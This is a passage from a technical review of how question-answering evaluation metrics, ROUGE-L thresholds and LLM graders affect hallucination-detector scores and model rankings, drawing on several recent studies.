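| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | 26.8 | 74.9 | 98.7 |
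| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | 91.7 | 64.6 | 92.6 |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting candidates that matched the new reference. Qwen also often accepted candidates that contradicted it, 35% of the time here and 77% on a set of science questions. GPT-5 made far fewer errors of both kinds, but still accepted 7% of the candidates that contradicted the new reference.

Random replacements are an extreme test. When the new reference was wrong but plausible, GPT-4o accepted 71% of the candidates that matched it, up from 27%. In ordinary grading the reference is usually right, and a grader that ignores a mistaken one may improve the result. Ignoring the reference does more harm when a test uses invented facts or when a fact has changed since the grader was trained. However, the new references reduced accuracy less for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change.

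GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ-open was 37.3 points lower with random replacement references than with the original ones. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 22.5 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the gap to 40.3 points.

### Cost and reproducibility

Li and colleagues measured the resources needed to score 10,000 answers. Prometheus 2 is a downloadable language model trained to grade long answers.

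| Scorer | Time | Disk space | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or token F1 | 3 seconds | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | none |
| BERTScore or the RoBERTa scorer | 5 minutes | 499 MB | none |
| Prometheus 2 | 18.7 hours | 12 GB | none |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 hours | unknown | about $120 |

BERTScore, the RoBERTa scorer and Prometheus 2 ran on a graphics card. More expensive scorers were not always more accurate. Prometheus 2, for example, marked "No." wrong when the reference was "No". The GPT-4 fee dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current prices.

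BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, or 33 minutes for 10,000 answers. CAP needs more computation than simple metrics because it writes the statements and then compares them in both directions. Large graders may be unnecessary for simple comparisons with a reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at around 10 billion parameters and did not improve when the grader reasoned before giving its verdict.

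Anyone can reproduce an overlap score with the same software and settings, or a downloaded network's score with the same version of the network. Scores from a grader that runs on a company's servers are harder to reproduce because the company can update or withdraw the model. Naming a dated version of the model helps while that version remains available, but other researchers also need the exact prompt. In the tests with swapped references, GPT-4o lost 49 points of accuracy on science questions with one widely used grading prompt and 74 with another.

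## Turning a score into a right-or-wrong label

Token F1, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT return numbers on a scale, but many studies need a yes or no for each answer. Researchers then pick a threshold, often one used in earlier papers, and count every answer that reaches it as correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists four papers that used 0.5 for ROUGE-L, two that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0, and one that used 0.3 for token F1.

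### How a threshold limits answer length

Suppose a correct answer has c tokens and contains all r tokens of the reference. Its token F1 is 2r/(c + r), and so is its ROUGE-L with β = 1 if the tokens appear in the right order. The answer reaches a threshold t only if

c ≤ r(2/t − 1).

The table gives the longest answer that passes.

| Threshold | One-token reference | Two-token reference | Three-token reference |
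|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 tokens | 38 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 5 tokens | 11 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 3 tokens | 6 | 9 |

With a threshold of 0.3 and a one-token reference, a five-token answer containing it scores 0.33 and passes, while a six-token answer scores 0.29 and fails. Longer references allow more extra words, so the same wording can pass on one question and fail on another. An answer with nine extra words fails with a one-token reference, scoring 0.18, but passes with a three-token reference, scoring 0.40.

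*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives two examples that no single threshold can label correctly. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a 12-word sentence that named the author and ended with the right year. The reference is just "1813", so token F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes". The reference is "24 episodes", so token F1 is 0.5. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct sentence also accepts the wrong number.

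### Tuning the threshold

If people have labelled some answers, researchers can choose the threshold that best reproduces those labels. Bulian and colleagues did this on their training pairs and then applied the result to their development set, where the pattern was the same as on the test set:

| Metric | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 75.6% | 84.4% |
| BERTScore | 73.6% | 73.8% |
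| BEM | 89.4% | 90.0% |

Token F1 gained almost nine points, which means its scores separated right from wrong answers fairly well and 0.5 was a poor threshold. BERTScore gained almost nothing and remained far below BEM, probably because its scores for equivalent and non-equivalent answers overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well. BEM also gained little, but that is because it had already been trained to score equivalent answers above 0.5.

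The tuned figures may understate the best achievable accuracy, because the most accurate threshold usually depends on the share of pairs that people accept, which was 69.9% in the training set but only 46% in the development set. Tuning the threshold on the development pairs themselves might have helped BERTScore slightly more.

The best threshold can be far from the usual ones when models write long answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person check 900 answers from three models for factual errors. They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table shows each model's best threshold and the resulting Cohen's kappa with the person's labels.

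| Answers from | ROUGE-L threshold | Kappa | BERTScore threshold | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

At a threshold of 0.03, an answer of up to 65 tokens can pass by containing a one-token reference, so almost any shared word is enough. As a result, the ROUGE-L labels for Mistral missed 83 of its 153 wrong answers. Higher thresholds would have caught more wrong answers but rejected more correct ones, and overall agreement would have been lower. Kappa between two people was 0.81, well above what either metric reached even with a threshold chosen on the same answers used to test it. When the researchers chose thresholds on two thirds of the answers and tested them on the rest, kappa was between 0.32 and 0.49.

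### Labels as the test of a hallucination detector

These labelling errors have had a large effect on research into hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models make. A hallucination detector tries to flag such statements without a reference answer, usually by estimating how uncertain the model was. To test the detector, researchers still need to know which answers were wrong, and many have decided this by applying a threshold to ROUGE-L or token F1 scores.

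Evaluations of uncertainty scores usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Computing AUROC requires right-or-wrong labels, so the threshold used to assign them affects the result, even though the uncertainty scores themselves need no threshold.

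In this invented example, every reference is one token long and the ROUGE-L threshold is 0.3. The "length detector" counts tokens and scores longer answers as more doubtful.

| Answer | Tokens | Uncertainty from a good detector | Person's label | ROUGE-L label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | correct | correct |
| B | 3 | 0.7 | wrong | wrong |
| C | 4 | 0.3 | correct | correct |
| D | 9 | 0.2 | correct | wrong |
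| E | 12 | 0.9 | wrong | wrong |

The person labels three answers correct and two wrong, which gives six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The good detector puts all six pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 1, while the length detector puts four in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.67.

ROUGE-L marks D wrong only because D is long. There are again six pairs, but the length detector, which only counts tokens, now orders five of them as the labels require, so its AUROC rises to 0.83. This one wrong label also lowers the good detector's AUROC from 1.0 to 0.83, because it correctly rated D more likely to be right than C.

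Real detectors can depend on length too. One of the simplest multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for 20.

### The same answers under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much this matters, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. It labels each answer once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a grader. The table shows AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, without example answers in the prompt.

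| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Grader labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. EigenScore and eRank measure how varied the model's internal representations are.

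Under ROUGE-L labels, eRank was the best of the proposed detectors, though measuring the answer's length did slightly better. Under grader labels, semantic entropy was the best. For Mistral, EigenScore and eRank had correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 with answer length, compared with 0.63 for semantic entropy, whose performance dropped less when the labels changed. Length may not explain every drop, since perplexity fell the furthest of the proposed detectors although its correlation with length was −0.42.

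The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, calculated by dividing the difference between the two scores, 0.268, by the lower score, 0.584. A drop is usually divided by the original score, here 0.852, which gives 31%. Either percentage is hard to interpret because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity's margin over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

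The accuracy figures explain the gap. Mistral was prompted to answer "as briefly as possible" but often did not. ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers correct and the grader marked 39.0%, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the grader accepted. A detector that picks out short answers does well against ROUGE-L labels.

Results for Llama changed less. Its average for semantic entropy was 0.751 under ROUGE-L labels and 0.760 under grader labels, though on TriviaQA the score rose from 0.769 to 0.832. Putting five short example answers in the prompt narrowed the gap between results under the two sets of labels. Llama's average for perplexity was then nearly the same under both (0.783 and 0.784), but Mistral's eRank on NQ-Open still fell from 0.874 to 0.698.

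#### The human check

Three people also judged 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. In the paper's table of results, ROUGE-L detected hallucinations with a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957, while the grader had a precision of 0.736 and the same recall. Agreement with people was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the grader. The paper's text describes ROUGE-L as having high recall and low precision in one place, which matches the table, but high precision in another.

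These numbers are consistent with a sample of 70 hallucinations and 130 correct answers, if agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa. ROUGE-L and the grader would then each have flagged 67 of the hallucinations, but ROUGE-L would also have flagged 100 of the correct answers, compared with 24 for the grader.

The researchers say they deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE-L and the grader disagreed. The two can't have disagreed on all 200, since each flagged nearly every hallucination, but disagreements must be over-represented. The agreement figures therefore describe difficult cases and are little guide to how often either method is right on ordinary answers. They still support the view that ROUGE-L's typical mistake here was rejecting a correct answer.

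#### BERTScore, BLEU and repeated sentences

The researchers also tested whether other metrics could replace ROUGE-L, treating the grader's labels as the truth. In this test, AUROC is the probability that a metric scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Metric | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 |

ROUGE-L ranked the answers better than BERTScore did, so switching to BERTScore would probably have made the labels worse. The figures suggest that the threshold of 0.3 caused much of the labeling error. ROUGE-L usually scored correct answers above wrong ones, but it still scored most of Mistral's correct answers below the threshold.

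In a further test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no facts. On NQ-Open, a detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.843 to 0.919 after four. The detector was probably perplexity, since the starting values match perplexity's. A paper could have reported these gains as progress in detecting hallucinations.

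### Random errors and shared errors

Every labelling method makes some mistakes, and mistakes unrelated to the detector are fairly harmless. Santilli and colleagues derive how such mistakes affect AUROC. Let a be the share of "correct" labels that are right and b the share of "wrong" labels that are right. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5).

If a is 0.95 and b is 0.65, the factor is 0.6. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then appears to score 0.68, and one with 0.70 appears to score 0.62. Both scores drop, but their order is unchanged. As long as a + b is greater than 1, random errors pull every detector's score toward 0.5 and can't inflate it on average, so they are a poor explanation for why some detectors scored higher under ROUGE-L's labels than under the more accurate ones.

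The formula no longer holds if the label errors and the detector's scores both depend on the same property of the answer, such as its length. Suppose the labels wrongly mark long answers as incorrect. The measured AUROC is then too high if the detector rates long answers as more likely to be wrong, and too low if it rates them as more likely to be right. More data won't correct this error, because it is the same in every batch.

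To test this, Santilli and colleagues ran eight detection methods on four models and four datasets, changing only the rule that labelled the answers. The ranking of the methods changed with the rule. Baselines that measured only length were competitive when the labels came from overlap metrics or embeddings, but came last when a language-model grader or AlignScore, a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether two texts are consistent, supplied the labels.

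Four people rated each of 450 answers, and the grader and AlignScore also agreed best with these ratings. The raters were told to accept extra detail unless it contradicted the reference, which puts any metric that penalises length at a disadvantage. ROUGE-L recall agreed next best with a threshold of 1, which requires an answer to contain the whole reference. Unlike F1, recall ignores the answer's length.

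Factors other than length could also distort the results. Rare words may both make a model less certain and reduce overlap with the reference. If the same language model grades the answers and forms part of the detector, its mistakes may favour that detector.

### ROUGE-L, BLEURT and a grader compared

*Shaking to Reveal* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from ROUGE-L, BLEURT and the language model DeepSeek-V3 by using them to score 13 detectors on four datasets. DeepSeek-V3 also rated similarity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers rated above 0.5 as correct. The table shows AUROC for some of the detectors on Llama-3-8B's answers to TruthfulQA.

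| Detector | DeepSeek-V3 labels | ROUGE-L labels | BLEURT labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP | 0.734 | 0.745 | 0.739 |
| Linear probe | 0.687 | 0.718 | 0.724 |
| Perplexity | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| EigenScore | 0.563 | 0.676 | 0.537 |
| CCS | 0.539 | 0.681 | 0.523 |

SSP is the researchers' own method, which adds a distracting sentence to the answer and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. The linear probe and CCS also use internal representations. Perplexity appears useless and CCS fairly good with ROUGE-L labels, but perplexity is clearly ahead of CCS with BLEURT or DeepSeek-V3 labels.

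Averaged over the four datasets, the differences are much smaller. SSP came first for both models under all three sets of labels. Computed from the published averages, the Spearman correlation between the detector rankings under DeepSeek-V3 and ROUGE-L labels is 0.94 for Llama and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Between the rankings under DeepSeek-V3 and BLEURT labels, it is 0.90 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B. BLEURT therefore had no consistent advantage over ROUGE-L as a source of labels. Luo and colleagues did not check the labels against human judgments, so the comparison can't establish which set was most accurate.

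The effect was probably weaker than for Mistral because the answers were shorter, though the paper doesn't report their length. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) offers some support for this explanation. On short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing token F1 labels with a grader's labels lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.10 for all six detectors but didn't change their order.

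Poor labels may also make a good detector look weak. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four detectors on two small models. The detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but did poorly on TruthfulQA, where answers were labeled by counting the tokens they shared with the multiple-choice options. The researchers blame the labels, but those questions may also have been harder for the detectors, because a model may repeat the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests with complete confidence.

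### Choosing labels to suit a detector

If rankings depend on the labels, a researcher can make a method look better by choosing labels that favour it. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried this in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They counted how often each detector ranked in the top three, first with results averaged over several graders and then with the labelling rule that suited it best. The share of top-three rankings rose from 12.5% to 50% for a detector based on the least probable token, and from 31% to 56% for one based on answer length.

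The *TruthTorchLM* toolkit (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) makes such changes easy by letting users choose ROUGE, exact match, BLEU or a grader to label answers. Papers still differ in the labels they use. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) labels answers with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.5, so when the reference is one token, an answer longer than three tokens cannot be marked correct. Its detector is based on effective rank, the same quantity as eRank, so its results would be worth repeating with other labels. *CHORD* (2026) uses a grader because of the errors in ROUGE-L labels.

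Using a grader removes the length limit but still requires other decisions, including how to word the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's kappa with a person was between 0.02 and 0.31 when the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, and between 0.62 and 0.78 when it asked about factual correctness. To reduce the influence of any one grader or prompt, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately for several combinations of grader and prompt, then averaging the results. They found little benefit beyond about ten combinations.

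Researchers also have to decide how to label a refusal to answer. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, while *CHORD* groups them with correct answers. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, so switching from one rule to the other would change the label of 19% of its responses.

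## How the choice of metric changes which model looks better

The choice of metric can change how models rank. If a metric scores every model 10 points too low, the scores are wrong but the gaps between models are still correct. If it underestimates one model more than another, the gap between them is wrong too. If that error favours the weaker model by more than the true gap, the metric ranks the weaker model higher.

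For two models A and B, let H be a model's average human score, M its average score from the metric, and E = M − H the metric's average error. Then

M(A) − M(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [E(A) − E(B)].

An error that affects both models equally cancels, but one that comes from a single model's style of answering does not.

One extra word per answer can make the more accurate model score lower. Suppose every reference is one word long. Model A always answers in one word and is right 60% of the time, while model B is right 80% of the time but adds one word to every answer. A scores 60% on both exact match and token F1. B scores 0% on exact match and 53% on token F1, because each of its correct answers gets an F1 of only 0.67.

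### Twelve systems on 301 questions

Kamalloo and colleagues compared 12 systems on 301 random questions from NQ-open. Ten of the systems search Wikipedia and reply with a short phrase. The other two use the language model InstructGPT, one with the question alone and one with 64 example questions and answers before it. The table shows five of the 12 systems, with scores in percent.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | People |
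|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT without examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT with examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

The examples raised InstructGPT's score by 21.3 points on exact match and 23.0 on token F1, but by only 4.4 when humans judged the answers. About four fifths of the exact-match gain therefore came from format, because the examples showed the model how short the reference answers were. Exact match and token F1 ranked the two versions correctly but exaggerated the difference between them.

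The ranking of InstructGPT against the other systems also changed with the metric. On exact match, DPR scored 12 points higher than InstructGPT prompted with examples. Human judges scored DPR 17 points lower than InstructGPT and ranked it last of the ten systems.

Across all 12 systems, Kendall's τ with the human order was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1 and 0.70 for BEM. Most of the disagreement comes from the two versions of InstructGPT. Without them, τ calculated from the published scores is about 0.66 for exact match, 0.84 for token F1 and 0.94 for BEM. Token F1 thus ranked systems with a similar style quite well but failed when the comparison included a model with a different style.

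BEM and the InstructGPT grader made the opposite mistake, scoring InstructGPT higher without examples than with them. Without examples, the model tended to write long statements with additional details. People rejected 86 of these answers, 47 of which contained claims that the annotators could not trace to any source. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of the 47, and BEM accepted 18. On 301 questions, 30 wrong acceptances add 10 points to the score, enough to account for the 9.3-point lead the grader gave to answers written without examples. When GPT-4 was the grader, it accepted only 9 of the 47.

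#### Sampling error

A score of 75.8% on 301 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. InstructGPT with examples led FiD-KD and EMDR² by 2.7 points, or eight questions. Since every system answered the same questions, the lead would be significant under the usual paired test only if InstructGPT and the other system received different verdicts on 16 questions or fewer. That is unlikely for systems that work so differently. The sample clearly shows that exact match placed InstructGPT far too low, but it can't establish which system was best.

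Even which system scored highest on exact match depended on the questions used. EMDR² came first on the sample of 301 questions, while another system, R2-D2, came first on the full set of 3,610.

The researchers repeated the comparison with seven of the systems on 444 older questions whose reference answers are regular expressions, patterns that can match several spellings of an answer. Scores based on these patterns were on average 9.9 points lower than scores from people, but the order of the systems stayed the same except for the two versions of InstructGPT. Some of the gaps between the other five systems also changed.

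#### Ignoring the extra words

Token recall does not penalise long answers. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, responses that people accepted averaged 0.45 in token F1 and 0.85 in recall, while responses they rejected averaged 0.10 and 0.23. Recall gave wrong answers more credit than F1 did, but it also left a wider gap between right and wrong answers. Instruction-following models were about as accurate as models trained specifically for these tests when judged by the metrics that agreed best with people.

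### Five systems in EVOUNA

A metric can be close to the human scores on average and still rank models badly. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces EVOUNA, a dataset of human judgments of five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. One system, FiD, is search-based and trained to give short answers, and the other four are language models or chatbots from early 2023.

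The table covers Natural Questions. The human column gives the percentage of answers that people accepted, and the other columns show how far each automatic method was above or below that figure.

| System | People | Lexical matching | BERTScore | GPT-3.5 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | −14.5 | −15.1 | −25.8 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 | −17.0 | −4.3 | −12.6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | −15.1 | −1.1 | −10.0 |
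| FiD | 68.9 | −9.7 | +13.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | −14.8 | +5.4 | −6.7 |

Lexical matching scored systems 14 points too low on average, but the error was similar for most of them, so its ranking differed from the human one only by swapping FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 (Kendall's τ = 0.8). BERTScore's average error was only −0.3 points, but its errors for individual systems ranged from +13.6 to −15.1. It ranked FiD first and Bing Chat last, while people ranked FiD fourth and Bing Chat first (τ = −0.2).

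To apply BERTScore, the researchers added the question to both the reference answer and the model's answer, and accepted every answer that scored above 0.5. They suggest that extra information in an answer easily affects the score, and Bing Chat's answers contained a lot of it. Extra information also affected the GPT-3.5 grader, which ranked the models in the same order as BERTScore. The grader's labels matched human ones on 93.6% of FiD's answers but only 69.5% of Bing Chat's.

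On TriviaQA, lexical matching scored all five systems 7.4 to 8.1 points too low. It ranked them in the same order as people did (τ = 1.0) and left the gaps between them almost unchanged. BERTScore's τ was 0.6, higher than on Natural Questions, but it now put FiD last, accepting 56.8% of its answers when people accepted 81.5%. A correction worked out for a model on one test may therefore make its score less accurate on another. BERTScore's threshold may be partly responsible, as Wang and colleagues found that results on many of the datasets were very sensitive to it.

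The researchers used two different rules for "lexical matching": exact match for FiD and containment match for the language models. Under containment match, FiD's score would be the same as its exact-match score or higher. FiD was already ranked too high on Natural Questions, and another 2.7 points would have put it above ChatGPT-4 as well. Lexical matching thus produced a good ranking partly because the rule was chosen to suit each system's style.

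The paper also gives two conflicting sets of human scores for Natural Questions. In the set not used here, ChatGPT-3.5 comes last with 63.0, GPT-3.5 has 70.3, and ChatGPT-4 is ahead of Bing Chat. The scores used here are probably right, because the published accuracy and F1 of lexical matching imply human scores of about 73 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 65 for GPT-3.5. With the other set, BERTScore's τ would still be −0.2, but lexical matching's would fall to 0.4. On TriviaQA, the models are in the same order in both sets.

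With about 3,000 questions, each system's score has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. Bing Chat's 1.1-point lead over ChatGPT-4 is therefore uncertain, but its 11-point lead over FiD is clear.

### Two strong models on SQuAD

Luke and XLNet held the top two places on the SQuAD leaderboard when Bulian and colleagues compared them. Luke led on every measure, by 1.2 points on exact match, 0.8 on token F1 and 1.0 on BEM, but by only 0.1 when people judged the answers.

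The models' ranking depends on how the answers that matched no reference are judged. Judging from the published totals, people accepted about 71% of these answers from XLNet and 68% from Luke. XLNet lost more points for wording, and human judges restored more of them. Luke may simply have been better at starting and ending its answers on the same words as SQuAD's annotators.

The 0.8-point lead on token F1 is larger than sampling error would easily produce, even if the published margins of about 0.2 points per score are doubled. A larger test would make the lead more certain, but the lead would be no better as evidence of which model is right more often.

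BEM came closer than token F1 to the human ratings of both models, but it still distorted the gap between them. It scored XLNet 0.7 points too low and Luke 0.3 points too high, and these small errors created most of Luke's one-point lead. When two models are this close, a metric can rank them reliably only if its errors are nearly the same for both.

Against a much weaker model, token F1 was accurate. XLNet's lead over BiDAF was 13.4 points both on token F1 and with human judges.

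### Answer length on Reddit questions

The comparisons so far can be checked against human judgements. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had no human judgements in *RECOM*, but they tested how much of an apparent difference between models was due to length. They gave five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters the same 11,528 Reddit questions, most of them about opinions or experiences. The references were the direct replies Reddit users had posted, with a median of 14 per question.

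The models were prompted to answer in fewer than 50 words, but their answers still differed greatly in length. The table shows rescaled BERTScore, and all scores are in percent.

| Model | Words per answer | BERTScore precision | ROUGE-L, best reply | ROUGE-L, average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 27.1 | 21.1 | 5.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 19.1 | 18.1 | 6.4 |
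| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 6.6 |

BERTScore precision ranks the models in exact order of answer length, with the shortest first, because a short Reddit reply can cover a larger share of a short answer than of a long one.

The researchers measured the gap between two models with Cohen's d, an effect size. They divided the average difference between the models' scores on each question by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The largest gap in BERTScore precision was 0.63.

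They then fitted one straight line to all five models' answers, predicting the score from the number of words, and kept only what the line did not explain:

adjusted score = score − (a + b · words).

After this adjustment, the largest gap fell from 0.63 to 0.09, and for BERTScore's F1 it fell from 0.53 to 0.11. MoverScore is a related metric based on how far one text's embeddings must move to match the other's. Its largest gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so length does not explain every difference between these models.

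If concise answers really are better, the adjustment removes that advantage along with the bias. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how much of the 0.63 reflected better answers. Three language-model graders gave the five models nearly equal scores for how well they reflected the replies, with effect sizes of 0.16 at most. Their relevance scores differed more, with effect sizes of up to 0.57, but favored the models with longer answers, the reverse of BERTScore's order.

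ROUGE-L can rank models differently depending on whether it scores an answer against the closest reply or averages over all replies, and either result can be reported as ROUGE-L. Qwen comes second and Llama fourth with the closest reply, but Llama comes first and Qwen last with the average. The rankings can differ because a short answer may match one reply closely but share few words with the rest.

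As usual, raw BERTScores were high, with F1 between 85.3% and 86.6%. As a baseline, the researchers paired each question's replies with an answer to a different question, and the average F1 was still 84.3%. The correct pairings scored only 1 to 3 points higher than these random ones.

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), an earlier paper on the same project, had no baseline of random pairings. It reported that four models' answers had a cosine similarity above 99% with the references and concluded that the models preserved the references' meaning. In the later study, which used networks trained to compare sentences, the similarity was about 29% for real answers and 5% for random pairings.

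The earlier paper also used summaries of the replies as references. Gemma2-9B ranked second of four models on BERTScore precision but last on recall, so its rank changed even within a single metric.

### Other comparisons from 2026

#### Changing only the prompt

A direct way to isolate the effect of format is to keep the same model and change its answering instructions. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, using GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations. Token F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another, and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The researchers attribute the whole difference to wordiness, but a prompt can also change how many answers are right, so the 34-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is better read as an upper limit on the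 effect of format. Still, a researcher who compared two memory systems, each with its own prompt, could easily mistake such a gap for better memory.

#### Which way length pushes the score

Longer answers do not always lose. The effect depends on whether a metric penalises unmatched words or mainly rewards matched ones.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models for German public administration and found that BERTScore penalised long summaries. Mistral Large 3 ranked 16th on BERTScore but first on factual correctness, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked 29th on BERTScore but second on factual correctness. To measure factual correctness, a language model splits the summary and the reference into separate claims and compares those, which filters out most of the padding. The two measures disagreed in this way only for the six models whose summaries were more than three times as long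 as the references, and the other 33 ranked consistently. BERTScore's lower rankings for the six may still be justified, because a summary that long has failed at part of its task.

*Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about images of plants. When two language-model graders replaced the overlap metrics, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and Llama-4-Maverick each fell eight places, and the small Mistral-3B rose seven. The paper attributes the falls to wordy answers that had received too much credit for overlap. An answer that mentions more terms has more chances to include the right one. However, the top five models stayed in the same order, and half of the models moved by no more than two places.

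#### Rankings that held

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which compared ways of answering questions about long documents, also found that token F1 and a GPT-5 grader ranked the experimental conditions identically, although the grader gave higher scores throughout. On answerable questions, however, giving the model the whole document had a larger advantage over retrieving selected passages under the GPT-5 grader than under token F1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to explain their yes-or-no answers, which lowered their token F1 but not the grader's scores.

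In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), BERTScore's ranking of models on Arabic medical questions loosely matched human judgement, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.98 for a language-model grader. A ranking with a correlation of 0.72 can separate strong models from weak ones but still put several of the models in between in the wrong order.

Most of these studies measured reversals against language-model graders, whose judgments are also affected by length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five graders on pairs of answers in which one had extra text. Three favored the longer answer, Claude slightly favored the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. If a grader and an overlap metric disagree about a wordy model, either could be wrong. *Thinking Like a Botanist* offers stronger evidence on this point because its graders ranked the models similarly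 to people who judged 300 of the exchanges without knowing which model had produced them.

### When a ranking survives

A metric ranks two models correctly when the true gap between them is larger than the difference in the metric's errors on them. In EVOUNA's results on Natural Questions, the error of lexical matching differed by up to 7.3 points between systems. Every pair of systems whose human scores were further apart than that kept its order under lexical matching. The only pair whose order reversed, FiD and ChatGPT-3.5, was 4.1 points apart in the human scores.

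Models with similar training and answer lengths tend to have similar errors, which is why token F1 ranked the ten search-based systems well. Overlap metrics are therefore more useful for comparing versions of one system than for comparing a concise system with a chatbot. However, a new prompt or further training can change the style of answers even between versions of one system.

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) found that the learned metric XCOMET misranked systems, even though it had agreed with people more than any other metric in a 2023 translation competition. Among 15 Chinese-to-English systems, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system but −10.2 for the worst, on a scale where errors subtract points.

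To measure this effect, they fitted one curve to the data from all the systems to predict human ratings from XCOMET scores. They then used the curve to predict each system's average rating and subtracted its actual average. The prediction was 0.8 points too low for the best system and 2.0 too high for the worst, which moved the worst from 15th place to 12th. Another system's prediction was almost exact, but the system still fell two places because the predictions for the two systems just behind it were about 0.3 too high and the human ratings of all three were within 0.1 of one another.

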